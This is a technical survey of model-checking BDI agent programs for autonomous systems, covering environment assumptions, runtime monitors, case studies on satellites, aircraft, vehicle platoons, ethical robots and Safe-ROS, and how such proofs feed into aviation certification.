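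Nobody can completely model physical things such as a street, a gripper or the weather. Engineers often describe physical systems as hybrid automata, in which each state has its own equations for quantities such as position and speed. Dennis and colleagues, in the 2013 work that recommended checking an agent's beliefs, argue that tools for hybrid automata handle complex decision-making poorly and often have to analyse the whole system at once. They add that a detailed model of the world contains many assumptions, some so deep in the code that even the modellers may overlook them.

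### Arbitrary percepts instead of a simulated world

Their method checks the decision-making agent alone and leaves continuous control to other techniques. It works best with an abstraction engine, a component that turns sensor data into facts the agent can reason about. For example, when the pressure in a satellite's fuel line falls below a threshold, the abstraction engine adds the fact that the thruster is broken. The agent receives nothing else from its sensors, so a verifier can find every possible percept in the abstraction engine's code. The method has five steps:

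1. Write the agent and list every percept and message it can receive.
2. Model check the agent while the environment supplies these inputs in arbitrary combinations.
3. If the result is too weak, add explicit assumptions about the environment and derive a stronger one.
4. If the agent changes, check it again. If only the knowledge of the environment changes, revise the assumptions.
5. For a system of several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by logical deduction.

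Each time the agent acts, the Java environment picks a random set of percepts, and JPF explores every possible choice. With k independent yes/no percepts there are 2ᵏ possible inputs, or 32 for five percepts and 1,024 for ten. Over three steps, five percepts give 32³ = 32,768 possible input sequences. Many sequences lead to the same state, so there are usually far fewer states than sequences, but JPF still has to try every input in each state it reaches.

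Dennis and colleagues limit the search by assuming that reasoning takes no time, so percepts change only when the agent acts. Their checks therefore do not cover cases where an obstacle appears while the agent is still deliberating.

### Rescue robots, satellites and a cruise control

In the simplest case study, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble, and its only percept is whether it sees the person. Dennis and colleagues verified that if the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also verified that if it never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square.

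These results concern only the robot's beliefs. The proof that the robot actually finds the person adds three assumptions: the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the person stays still. Either the robot believes at some point that it sees the person, and is then in the right square, or it eventually believes it has reached the person's square, in which case it is there and sees the person. An automatic prover confirmed the argument for this grid. The proof fails without the third assumption, because the robot and a moving person could keep missing each other.

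The second assumption is slightly too strong for the printed program, which first adds the belief that the robot is in a new square and then performs the move. The belief is therefore false during every move, so the theorem, read literally, does not apply to the real robot. It would be safer to assume only that the belief is correct once the robot has stopped.

Dennis and colleagues verified a system in which one robot searches for people trapped under rubble and a second lifts the rubble. They checked separately that the searcher sends a message after finding someone and that the lifter frees the person after receiving it, then combined the two results by assuming that messages arrive. In another version, the lifter keeps working until a sensor reports that the person is clear. They could not prove that this lifter ever succeeds, but they proved that it eventually either intends to free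 the person or believes the person is free.

The satellite program came from a separate project. Its developers had already tested it in simulation, with an agent that caused hardware failures, and on a physical test rig, where people pushed the satellites off course. Model checking still found situations that needed extra plans, such as a thruster reporting a new fault just after its repair. The table lists some of the results and the number of percepts or messages that could vary.

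| What was checked | Inputs varied | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and movement succeed, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| The same when one thruster can fail, assuming that repairs work | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster (any of three can fail) | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
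| If all four satellites respond, their leader eventually believes they are in a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| If all four respond, whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Going from two inputs to eight raised the number of input combinations from 4 to 256, and the number of states rose about 500-fold. The two checks also tested different properties, so the inputs do not account for all of the increase. In the second check, Dennis and colleagues varied only one thruster because assumptions about the other two made the property's automaton too large.

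The third case study, a cruise control, shows how verifying an agent can complement a proof about physics. Other researchers had used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that cars do not collide if they obey a rule about safe distances. Dennis and colleagues verified that their agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and changes lane only when it believes the change is safe. Together, the results support a claim about real cars, provided the software correctly calculates what is safe.

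### What carries over from the model to the world

As with a simplified agent program, a safety property that passes also holds in the real environment if the checker searches every run that can happen there. This is true even if the search also includes many runs that cannot happen.

A counterexample is spurious if it is a run that the environment model allows but the real environment does not. In the cruise control study, the checker also explored inputs in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. Dennis and colleagues were reluctant to call this impossible, because a faulty sensor could report both.

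The same reasoning applies to any liveness property that passes, but few do. An environment that supplies arbitrary percepts may never supply the one the agent is waiting for, so the courier might never learn that it has delivered the parcel. The verifier then has to make the property conditional on an assumption, as with the courier's picks. For the satellites, one such assumption was that after executing a movement plan, a satellite eventually believes it has reached its position.

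A verifier can write an assumption into the property or build it into the environment model. Every reader can see an assumption written into the property, but each addition enlarges the property's automaton, and AJPF failed on the satellite leader's fifth assumption. Building the assumption into the environment model makes the search smaller, but someone who reads only the property will not know that the checker skipped some runs.

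### Assumptions that shrink the search

Excluding impossible combinations of percepts can greatly reduce the number of inputs to check. If a robot has ten location percepts and exactly one is true at any time, the model checker has to consider 10 combinations instead of 1,024.

*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents a small language for writing assumptions about the environment. A "when" constraint allows one belief only while another holds, a "before" constraint fixes the order in which beliefs first appear, and a "cause" constraint links an action to the belief that must follow it. A compiler turns the constraints into a trace expression, which formally describes the permitted sequences of events, and then turns that expression into a Java environment for AJPF.

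They tried this on a cruise control with four percepts: safe, at the speed limit, driver accelerating and driver braking. The property was that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe it is safe again or be braking. With all 16 combinations of percepts allowed, the check took 7,378 states and 12 minutes 7 seconds. They then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 12 combinations, and that the driver accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit, which leaves 6 until the driver does so. With these assumptions, the check took 2,947 states and 4 minutes 33 seconds.

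The second assumption is doubtful. The agent accelerates towards the speed limit when the driver does nothing, so the car can reach the limit without the driver touching the pedal. Part of the saving therefore comes from excluding normal cruise control behaviour.

AJPF ran out of memory when checking a simulated Mars rover whose eight percepts could occur in all 256 combinations. With the constraints, it finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. Ruling out a mast or an arm that is both open and closed leaves 144 combinations, and further constraints fix the order of some percepts and the effects of commands. The result does not cover a jammed arm, because it depends on the assumption that the arm always moves as commanded.

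The property was that a rover patrolling waypoint *a* with its mast open and its arm closed eventually patrols waypoint *b* with the mast closed and the arm open. None of the listed constraints guarantees that a movement finishes, so one would expect a counterexample in which the rover waits at *a* forever. Anyone relying on this successful verification should first find out what excluded that run.

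### How a false assumption hid a crash

In the original cruise control program, the agent brakes in unsafe conditions even if the driver is accelerating. Ferrando and colleagues removed this behaviour so that the agent could not override the driver. The modified program fails the check with arbitrary percepts, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from ever braking. It passes under the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. In the simulator, a driver could break that assumption and crash the car.

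Ferrando and colleagues had anticipated this problem and used the same trace expression to generate a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and reports any event the assumptions do not allow. The monitor reported the violation when the unsafe acceleration occurred. This is the strongest published example for agent programs because it includes a real fault, a passing verification result that concealed it and a monitor that detected the false assumption. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) contains two cruise control agents with their constraints and results, so others can examine an earlier form of the experiment.

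The monitor took about half a millisecond per event, on traces of up to 500 events, and used almost no extra memory. But it only detects that the car has left the conditions covered by the check. A separate failsafe has to decide what to do next, and would have had very little time to do so in the simulated car.

### What a monitor can and cannot detect

A monitor checks only the part of a run that has already happened, so it can detect when the courier first perceives two locations at once, but it can never refute a liveness assumption, such as that a pick eventually succeeds. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes the usual solution, a monitor with three possible verdicts: true, false and not yet known. For the courier, an assumption with a deadline, such as "a pick succeeds within five attempts", is more useful. A monitor can report a violation after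 the fifth failure, and the environment model can include the same limit.

Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose monitoring actions by comparing their expected effects with what the agent perceives. Their published algorithm makes this comparison while the action is still running and marks the action as failed at the first mismatch. A rover's drive to a waypoint would be marked as failed immediately because the rover has not arrived yet, so the comparison also needs a deadline. The proposal is a research plan and includes no experiments. They assume that an agent needs verifying again after its plans change, but hope to identify cases where this is unnecessary.

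Monitors that read the agent's percepts also cannot detect a sensor that is consistently wrong. If the courier's location sensor reports the customer's address while the robot is next door, the sequence of percepts looks normal. Detecting the error requires a second source of information, such as a camera that reads the house number.

Choosing the assumption systematically also helps. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an algorithm that computes the weakest assumption under which a component is safe, meaning the one that excludes as little as possible. The component receives input from a neural network that is too complex to verify, so the monitor checks the network's outputs against the assumption. This would avoid unnecessary restrictions like the one on reaching the speed limit, but the method works on transition systems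 and would need adapting to agent programs.

The monitor may itself contain errors, and most deployed monitors have no proof of correctness. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes checking the monitor by running an independent tool on the same recorded events, which takes less work than a proof. On the rules that both could express, the second tool flagged five of the six moments at which the original monitor had reported a violation, and no others. Developers can investigate the specific event behind such a disagreement.

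### Reading a pass

When a property passes, the checker has explored all the runs of one program, on one interpreter, in one environment model. A claim about the deployed system also requires the following:

| Part | What must also be true | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The formula expresses the requirement and is not vacuous | Put a fault into the program that the check ought to find |
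| Environment model | It includes every sequence of percepts the real sensors can produce, or the report lists what it leaves out | Compare it with the abstraction engine's code and with recorded sensor data |
| Interpreter | It follows the language's semantics, including the choice between applicable plans, or the deployed agent uses the same interpreter | Run small programs whose behaviour is known |
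| Checker | The search finished, and any data it ignored cannot affect the agent's behaviour | Read the log and repeat the check with another tool if possible |
| Deployed platform | It runs the same program with the same settings, and its percepts have the same meaning and timing | Replay recorded percepts and compare the agent's decisions |

The satellite study contains a formula that would fail the test in the first row. Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that the leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions. The printed formula is:

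□B(left) → ¬(B(middle) ∧ B(right))

A leader that assigns the satellite to both left and middle satisfies this, because the part in brackets is true only if the satellite is also on the right. The □ also applies only to the condition. The correct version is □(B(left) → ¬(B(middle) ∨ B(right))), with similar formulas for the other positions. Checking the formula against a deliberately faulty leader that assigned both left and middle would have exposed the problem.

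The fourth and fifth rows matter even when the agent's code is unchanged. In vGOAL, a difference in waiting times was enough to invalidate a result. An update to the abstraction engine can also invalidate one, for example if it changes the meaning of "close to the customer" from within one metre to within ten.

### Reading a counterexample

A counterexample lists what the agent perceived and did at each step. The following procedure separates faults in the program from faults in the model:

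1. **Find the step at which the property becomes false**, or the loop that prevents it from becoming true. If the behaviour is acceptable, the property is wrong.
2. **Look at the agent's beliefs when it made the decision.** If a competent operator with the same information would have chosen differently, the program is probably at fault. Step 3 shows whether the fault matters.
3. **Ask whether the real sensors could produce these percepts in this order.** Include broken sensors, delayed messages and people who behave badly. If the sequence is possible, the program has to handle it. If it is not, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier can exclude the sequence and run the check again.
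4. **Replay the percepts on the deployed platform.** If the agent decides differently there, the interpreter or the translation does not match the platform.

Excluding a sequence in step 3 creates a new assumption, so the verifier should record the reason and, where possible, add a monitor. A verifier who excludes every inconvenient counterexample until the property passes may exclude a real failure. In the modified cruise control, for example, the counterexample looked like unreasonable driving, but it could also lead to a real crash.

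### When the check does not finish

The number of states an unfinished search has visited is a poor measure of how close it came to a proof. The total is unknown, so "two million states without an error" cannot be converted into a percentage. JPF also returns to the most recent untried choice first, so all two million states may follow from one early choice, such as the first pick succeeding.

A smaller check can support a definite claim if it finishes. If a search limited to ten actions finishes without finding a violation, no run in that environment model violates the safety property within its first ten actions. A limited search cannot establish a liveness property this way, because the agent might still succeed later. The verifier can also restrict the inputs, provided the claim states the restriction. For example, the satellite check with one unreliable thruster is complete for that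 thruster but does not cover the other two.

An honest report of an unfinished check gives the property, the inputs, the limit that stopped the search and any smaller check that finished.

### The courier's results

Suppose a courier agent can perceive whether it is at the depot, whether it is at the customer's, whether it holds the parcel and whether the parcel has been delivered. If any combination of these four percepts can occur, there are 16 possible inputs after each action. The property to verify is that the courier drops the parcel only when it believes it is at the customer's.

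The formula □(A(drop) → B(at_customer)) holds when the courier's percepts are always accurate, but fails when they can be wrong. In the counterexample, the courier believes it is at the customer's and drops the parcel, and its next percepts place it at the depot. The courier's decision was correct, but the property is faulty because, with A, the tool checks the belief only after the drop. The verifier should replace A with ID, the operator for intended actions, and have the tool check the intention before the courier performs the drop.

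Now suppose the drop can fail because a latch sticks. The courier tries to drop the parcel where it believes the customer is, the drop fails, and a corrected location reading shows that the courier is somewhere else. If the interpreter retries the failed action without testing the plan's condition again, the courier intends to drop the parcel while believing it is in the wrong place. Real location sensors do correct themselves, so this bug could occur in practice. The programmer can fix it by making the courier abandon the plan after a failure and choose again.

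Whether a third counterexample is spurious depends on the hardware. The verifier also checks that the courier never drives off with the parcel while it believes it is at the customer's. The checker finds a run in which the courier perceives both locations at once, and the interpreter selects the plan for moving because that plan comes first. The counterexample is spurious if both percepts come from a single position reading, because they can then never be true together. If they come from two radio beacons with overlapping ranges, the run is possible and the program needs to handle it.

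If the agent's position comes from a single reading, the verifier can assume that at most one location is true. It can also assume that the parcel is never both held and delivered. Together these assumptions reduce the 16 possible inputs to 9. For a courier that serves ten customers, which has 13 percepts, they reduce 8,192 possible inputs to 36. If the check over all 8,192 inputs ran out of memory and the check over the 36 passed, the result would show only that the property holds while the assumptions do, so a monitor should check for readings that violate them.

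If the drop rule passes after these corrections, then for every sequence of percepts the model allows, this program on this interpreter selects a drop only when it believes it is at the customer's door. To conclude that the courier never leaves a parcel at the wrong door, the verifier must also assume that the courier's location belief is true whenever it selects a drop, and that the robot does not move before the parcel leaves the gripper.

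Proving that the parcel eventually arrives takes more than the assumption that repeated picks eventually succeed, because the environment could still make the parcel disappear from the gripper on the way or never report the courier's arrival. The verifier also has to assume that the courier keeps hold of the parcel until the drop, that its moves eventually bring it to the customer's, that a drop eventually works, and that the sensors report each of these events.

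## Aircraft, road vehicles and robots verified so far

The courier is an invented agent with three rules. Researchers have also verified agents that fly simulated aircraft, join platoons of vehicles and stop robots. Those whose size is stated below have between one and 44 plans.

### Three Rules of the Air

The maker of a conventional aircraft doesn't have to prove that the pilot is competent, because the pilot holds a licence. If software replaces the pilot, someone has to show that it decides as a pilot should. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tried to do this with the Rules of the Air, which pilots in UK airspace must follow. They wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans that taxis, takes off, navigates, avoids other aircraft and lands. They checked three rules:

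- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each turns right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft makes all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft does not taxi without permission.

The full rules run to about 15,000 words. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), formalising all of them would not be practical, and some passages are ambiguous.

The environment consisted of a sensor unit, a navigation manager and an air traffic controller, which sent the agent messages at arbitrary moments. AJPF verified that the agent satisfied all three rules, taking minutes to hours for each. Spin took milliseconds to check a version in Promela, but that program was much simpler, so the times are not a fair comparison of the two tools.

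To test the method, Webster and colleagues planted a fault. The faulty agent gave collision avoidance no priority over navigation, so it turned right to avoid an aircraft and then left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when checking the first rule:

□(B(objectIsApproaching) → B(direction(right)))

This formula would miss a simpler fault, in which the agent ignores every warning. In the printed plan, the agent adds the belief that an object is approaching only after it sets its direction to the right. An agent that ignored every warning would never form that belief, so it would satisfy the formula. The sensor unit's warning reaches the agent as a separate belief, and a formula that began with that belief could detect both faults.

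The first two rules conflict if an aircraft has to turn near an aerodrome and meets another head-on. The Promela version of the second rule makes an exception for this case, but the Gwendolen version does not. Both Gwendolen formulas can be true only if the agent never believes that it must change heading near an aerodrome while also believing that an object is approaching.

Webster and colleagues then allowed the agent to break the first rule when safety required it. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision more likely, so the extended agent turns left. It turns right if the other aircraft is about to turn right or its next move is unknown. All three cases passed verification, but someone still has to judge whether a competent pilot would follow the amended rule.

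### From three rules to 23 properties

The 2011 agent ran only in its Java environment. Its successor, the Executive, flew an aircraft in a flight simulator. It went through eleven flight phases, from waiting at the ramp to taxiing in after landing, and requested information from seven subsystems in turn.

In 2014, Webster, Cameron and colleagues listed 23 properties of the Executive in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Eight came from the Rules of the Air, and the other fifteen from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of pilots but not spelled out in the rules. For example, the Executive must know its fuel level before it taxis, cruises or begins its approach.

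These properties rely more on other components than the 2011 ones did. The earlier formula required a direction to the right, while the new one requires only that the Executive eventually enter the phase "emergency avoid" after detecting an intruder. A separate route planner then chooses the turn. The study assumes that this planner, the sensors and the flight control system work correctly.

The formula for the weather rule is stricter than the rule itself. Under the rule, an aircraft that cannot contact its destination by radio must not set off for certain aerodromes while the forecast there is bad. The printed formula has the form □(bad conditions → □ waiting at ramp). The second □ requires the aircraft to stay at the ramp forever once conditions are bad, so an agent that correctly waited for better weather and then left would violate the formula.

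The AJPF model checker also found a fault that nobody had planted. One property required the Executive to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level, because an agent with two such beliefs might plan a route with the wrong one. AJPF reported a violation after exploring 28 states in less than six minutes. The Executive requested its fuel level at three points in a flight but deleted the answer at only two. Simulated flights had not exposed the fault because the aircraft always had enough fuel.

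After Webster and colleagues corrected the program, the property passed. The check covered 365 states in just under two hours, or about 20 seconds per state, compared with 1.4 seconds for the rubbish-collecting robots. JPF executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions, or 4.6 million per state.

The corrected program might still have two fuel beliefs for a while, because the property allows the agent to delete the old one after the new one arrives. To rule out the hazard, a verifier would have to check that the Executive never believes two different fuel levels at once.

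### Keeping 500 feet apart

Another rule forbids aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other. An environment that only sends messages such as "intruder detected" does not represent distances, so Webster and colleagues built a second one with positions, speeds and headings. They also reduced the Executive to the plans it needed for avoiding other aircraft. In this environment, a single intruder flew straight at the aircraft, at the same height, and never gave way.

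The property was that the Executive never believes the separation is unsafe, and the environment supplied that belief exactly when the distance fell below 500 feet. AJPF checked the property for sensor ranges from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps, and it held in all 1,001 cases.

Webster and colleagues then compared the environment model with the flight simulator, using the longest sensor range:

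| Source | Closest distance between the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 820 feet |
| First environment model | 1,129 feet |
| Environment model with gradual turns | 929 feet |

In the first model, the aircraft changed heading instantly. Adding the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second removed about two thirds of the error, and the property still held.

The remaining error of 109 feet is dangerous because the model overestimates the separation. If the model gave 550 feet at a shorter sensor range, the check would pass, but with the same error the simulator would give only 441 feet. A verifier could allow for this by requiring at least 609 feet in the model, but would still have to show that the error is no larger at shorter ranges.

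A more detailed environment can also make a check less general. When a sensor sends only "intruder" or "no intruder", the checker can try both. In a detailed model where no intruder ever comes close, the checker never explores the plans for avoiding one. Webster and colleagues suggest using several environment models with different levels of detail.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this kind of check on an aircraft's decisions necessary but not sufficient for confidence in autonomous aircraft.

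### Platoons: decisions in one tool, timing in another

A vehicle platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), a Gwendolen agent makes each vehicle's decisions, and feedback controllers handle the continuous driving. The main procedures are joining and leaving the platoon.

The researchers used AJPF to show that the agent follows the platoon's requirements and never deliberately chooses an unsafe option. AJPF cannot check timing, so they used Uppaal to check the timing of the whole platoon. Uppaal is a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks.

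Uppaal cannot read Gwendolen code, so the researchers made a simplified automaton of the agent by hand. To link the automata to the agent code, they extracted temporal formulas that describe what the automata do, without the timing.

In a hypothetical example, AJPF shows that a vehicle changes lane only if it believes the leader has agreed, and Uppaal shows that joining takes at most 30 seconds. The 30-second limit applies to the agent only if the Uppaal automaton includes everything the agent can do, so the link between them must establish this. If the agent can repeat its request after losing a message but the automaton cannot, joining may take longer. Checking a list of formulas reveals the difference only if one of them concerns repeated requests.

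The researchers planned to remove the manual step by having AJPF explore the agent's runs and build the automaton, much like its exports to Spin and PRISM. The delays on the automaton's transitions would still have to match those of the real vehicles.

Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added reasoning about space. A vehicle's reservation is the stretch of road it needs to operate safely. Before changing lane, the vehicle claims space in the new lane, and it turns the claim into a reservation if it decides the change is safe. This brings positions on the road into the verification but adds a third description of the system, which has to agree with the other two.

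### A taxi surrounded by obstacles

Fernandes and colleagues checked that their taxi agent chooses to hit the least damaging obstacle when a crash is unavoidable. The agent has four sets of plans and nine possible actions. It collects and delivers passengers on a grid, steers around fixed obstacles and learns about neighbouring squares as it moves.

The published check used one ride, with the taxi starting at (2,1) and obstacles at (1,1), (2,0) and (2,2). The taxi therefore begins in the kind of position where a crash can be unavoidable, so the property is unlikely to have passed just because that situation never arose. AJPF explored 25,465 states and reached a search depth of 444. Fernandes and colleagues say that they verified all the agent's plans, but the paper describes only this check.

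Each of the three obstacles can cause low, moderate or high damage, which gives 27 combinations. At least one obstacle causes low damage in 19 of them, and in another seven the least damage possible is moderate. In the last combination, all three cause high damage, so the choice makes no difference.

The grid has no moving traffic, and the damage in question is to the taxi. If engineers used this ranking on a real road, the agent might prefer hitting a pedestrian to hitting a wall.

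### What "ethical" means as a property

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a program that treats harm to people as worse than harm to the robot. Their "consequence engine" predicts the outcome of each action the robot could take and removes the actions with worse outcomes. The robot then chooses from the remaining actions in its usual way.

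The engine needs a severity score for each outcome and an order of priority among those affected. Suppose being safe scores 0, a collision 4 and falling into a hole 10. For an action *a*, let H(*a*) be the total score of the outcomes predicted for humans and R(*a*) the total for the robot. The engine keeps the actions with the lowest H, and among these, the ones with the lowest R. The remaining actions are considered "ethical".

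For example, a person is walking towards a hole, and the robot can either continue on its way or block the person's path:

| Action | H | R |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10, person falls into the hole | 0 |
| Block the path | 4, person collides with the robot | 4 |

The engine keeps only the second action, even though robots should normally avoid collisions. It would do so however large R was, because it uses effects on the robot only to break ties. Dennis and colleagues point out that the engine therefore cannot let severe damage to the robot outweigh a trivial inconvenience to a person. It also looks only one action ahead, and people have to supply the priorities.

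The first test of the engine used a five-by-five grid containing a robot, two humans and a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF verified that the robot always reaches its target. The claim that no human ever falls in was false, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person it needs to reach.

Dennis and colleagues then checked a weaker claim, that a person never falls in if they are in danger and the robot has a safe path to them. The printed formula has the form □(danger ∧ path) → □¬fallen. As in the satellite study, the first □ covers only the condition. The humans are not in danger at the start, so the condition is false and the formula is true whatever the robot does.

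PRISM gave more informative results. The first human never falls into the hole, while the second does with probability 0.71875 (23/32). The robot always moves to a far corner first, and from there the hole blocks its way to the second human.

A further check, independent of the grid, had the engine choose among four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: a human falling into the hole, the robot falling into the hole, a human having a collision, and the robot having a collision. That gives 16 possibilities per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 in all. Dennis and colleagues report that whenever the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole, every other action would do so too. Their formula for this property has the same misplaced □, but the property as described in words follows from the ranking rule.

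This check covers every prediction the engine could receive about four such actions, but not whether the predictions are right. The verified program also differs from the one that had run on robots. The earlier program combined several considerations in a weighted sum, while the verified version applies a strict order and ran only in Java. In the original experiments, small e-puck robots played both the robot and the humans. The robot always saved the "human" when there was only one. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

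In earlier work, Dennis and colleagues proved that an agent controlling an autonomous vehicle never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. They also proved that if it has no ethical plan, it chooses the least unethical one. Here too, "ethical" means following a ranking people supplied.

### Safe-ROS: an agent that can stop the robot

Another option is to leave the main controller unverified and add a small verified agent that can override it. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. The robot's navigation software uses ROS (Robot Operating System), a common framework for connecting robot software. The safety agent is a Gwendolen program with a single plan, which stops the robot and adds the belief "stopped" if an obstacle is too close.

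The agent sends its stop signal to a separate program, the orchestrator, which normally passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels. After a stop signal, the orchestrator replaces the commanded speeds with zero.

The original requirement was that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within five centimetres. AJPF cannot express "immediately", so Benjumea and colleagues checked this property instead:

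□(B(too_close) → ◇B(stopped))

"Eventually" is a weak guarantee at such a short distance, since a robot moving at one metre per second covers five centimetres in a twentieth of a second. The property also concerns a belief that the agent adds itself. If a programmer deleted only the stop action from the plan, the agent would still believe it had stopped, and the property would hold. Checking for the stop action itself, with □(B(too_close) → ◇A(stop_moving)), would detect this fault.

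The printed excerpt of the environment model supplies only the percept "stopped", chosen at random. Unless code outside the excerpt supplies "too close", the condition never arises and the property is vacuous. Benjumea and colleagues do not report the number of states or the time taken.

They also modelled the orchestrator in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. They proved that the model outputs zero speed when a stop is in force and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The real orchestrator is a Python program, and someone has to compare it with the model by hand.

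According to the paper, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but in the Dafny model a stop remains in force until a message cancels it. The proof therefore does not cover the paper's rule for starting again, which could matter if a stop signal arrives late.

Of the studies in this section, Safe-ROS has the most direct evidence from a physical robot. In simulation, the agent often stopped the robot near walls and other objects, even after the researchers adjusted the navigation software. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. They do not say how many trials they ran.

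The agent and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser sensor, so a sensor fault could give both wrong data. Benjumea and colleagues intend to separate the two programs in a final system. They acknowledge that stopping is not always safe, for example next to a hazard, and that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the current agent does. An agent would be more useful for a task such as guiding the robot back to the door, which they leave for future work.

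### A proposal for explaining decisions

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) predates Safe-ROS. It is also about robots in nuclear waste stores, but it reports no implementation or verification.

The proposal combines a BDI agent with an "explainer" and sends all the information in the system to both. If an operator asked why the robot went to waypoint C instead of B, the explainer would find the belief about an obstacle that caused the change. An inspector could ask why the robot can't go to a waypoint near a storage drum, and the agent would try out the instruction internally and report which rule prevents it.

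Such a trial would test one instruction in one situation, while a model checker would cover every situation in its environment model. The trial would also require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, so developers would have to ensure that a question could never trigger a real movement.

### Industrial involvement

Industry played a limited part in these studies. Researchers at BAE Systems advised on the 2011 aircraft agent, and BAE Systems and Airbus were partners in the centre that supported the work. The academic team wrote the agent themselves and suggested later obtaining the code of a real unmanned aircraft.

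The aircraft agents, the taxi, the consequence engine and Safe-ROS were all research prototypes. For Safe-ROS, a nuclear site operator or regulator would also have to accept the verification tools before anyone could use it in practice.

### The cases compared

| Case | Agent | What the researchers checked | Where the agent ran | Outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 2011 | 44 plans | Three rules, minutes to hours each | Java environment with arbitrary messages | Sensors, flight control |
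| Aircraft, 2014 | Eleven flight phases | 23 properties; one took 365 states and nearly two hours | Java environments and a flight simulator | Sensors, route planner, flight control |
| Platoon | One agent per vehicle | Decisions in AJPF, timing in Uppaal | Agent code in AJPF; hand-made automata in Uppaal | Feedback controllers, any behaviour missing from the automata |
| Taxi, 2017 | Four sets of plans, nine actions | Choice of obstacle, 25,465 states | Java grid with fixed obstacles | Sensors, steering, moving traffic |
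| Ethical choice, 2015 | A ranking rule and a list of priorities | 65,536 combinations of outcomes | Java grid and an abstract environment | Predictions, choice of priorities |
| Safe-ROS, 2025 | One plan | One property in AJPF, plus a Dafny model of the orchestrator | Simulation and a laboratory robot | Laser sensor, messages, stopping time, navigation |
| Hazardous environments, 2022 | Design only | Nothing | Nowhere | Everything |

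The verified agents are small, and they have not grown steadily. The first had 44 plans and the latest has one, though it runs on a real robot. The published state counts are also low, but checking a few hundred states took hours in the aircraft case.

Most of the proofs leave out the software that turns sensor data into beliefs and the steps that turn a decision into movement. The 500-foot check also modelled distance, but it covered only one intruder on one course and overestimated the separation. The platooning work also covered timing, using a second model that someone had to match to the code.

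Model checking exposed a fault that the aircraft's developers had planted and another that they had missed. But in four of the six verified cases (both aircraft studies, the ethical robot and Safe-ROS), at least one printed formula does not match the requirement it is meant to express. In most of these, checking a deliberately faulty agent would have revealed the mismatch: an aircraft that ignores warnings, an engine that puts the robot first, or a safety agent that never sends the stop signal.

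## What verification contributes to certification

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher et al.) defines certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with the regulations, and calls it a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Verification establishes only that a program has a particular property. Before approving a delivery robot for use on pavements, an authority would also have to consider its brakes, battery, cameras, maintenance and remote operators. Developers often present the evidence in an assurance case, an organised argument that the system is acceptable for its intended use. Verification could support one step of that argument by proving that the robot drops its parcel only where it believes the customer is.

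### How aviation credits a proof

Aviation has unusually detailed rules for formal proof. Its main software document is DO-178C, published by the US standards body RTCA in December 2011. The European counterpart is ED-12C. DO-178C sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Developers must meet more objectives when the possible failure is more severe. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C in *AC 20-115D*, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. The FAA described an earlier edition of its circular as neither mandatory nor a regulation, so developers may propose another route.

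DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), adds to, changes and replaces some of these objectives for developers who use formal methods. AdaCore, which makes programming tools, explains in its guide *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* that developers must use each supplement together with the main document.

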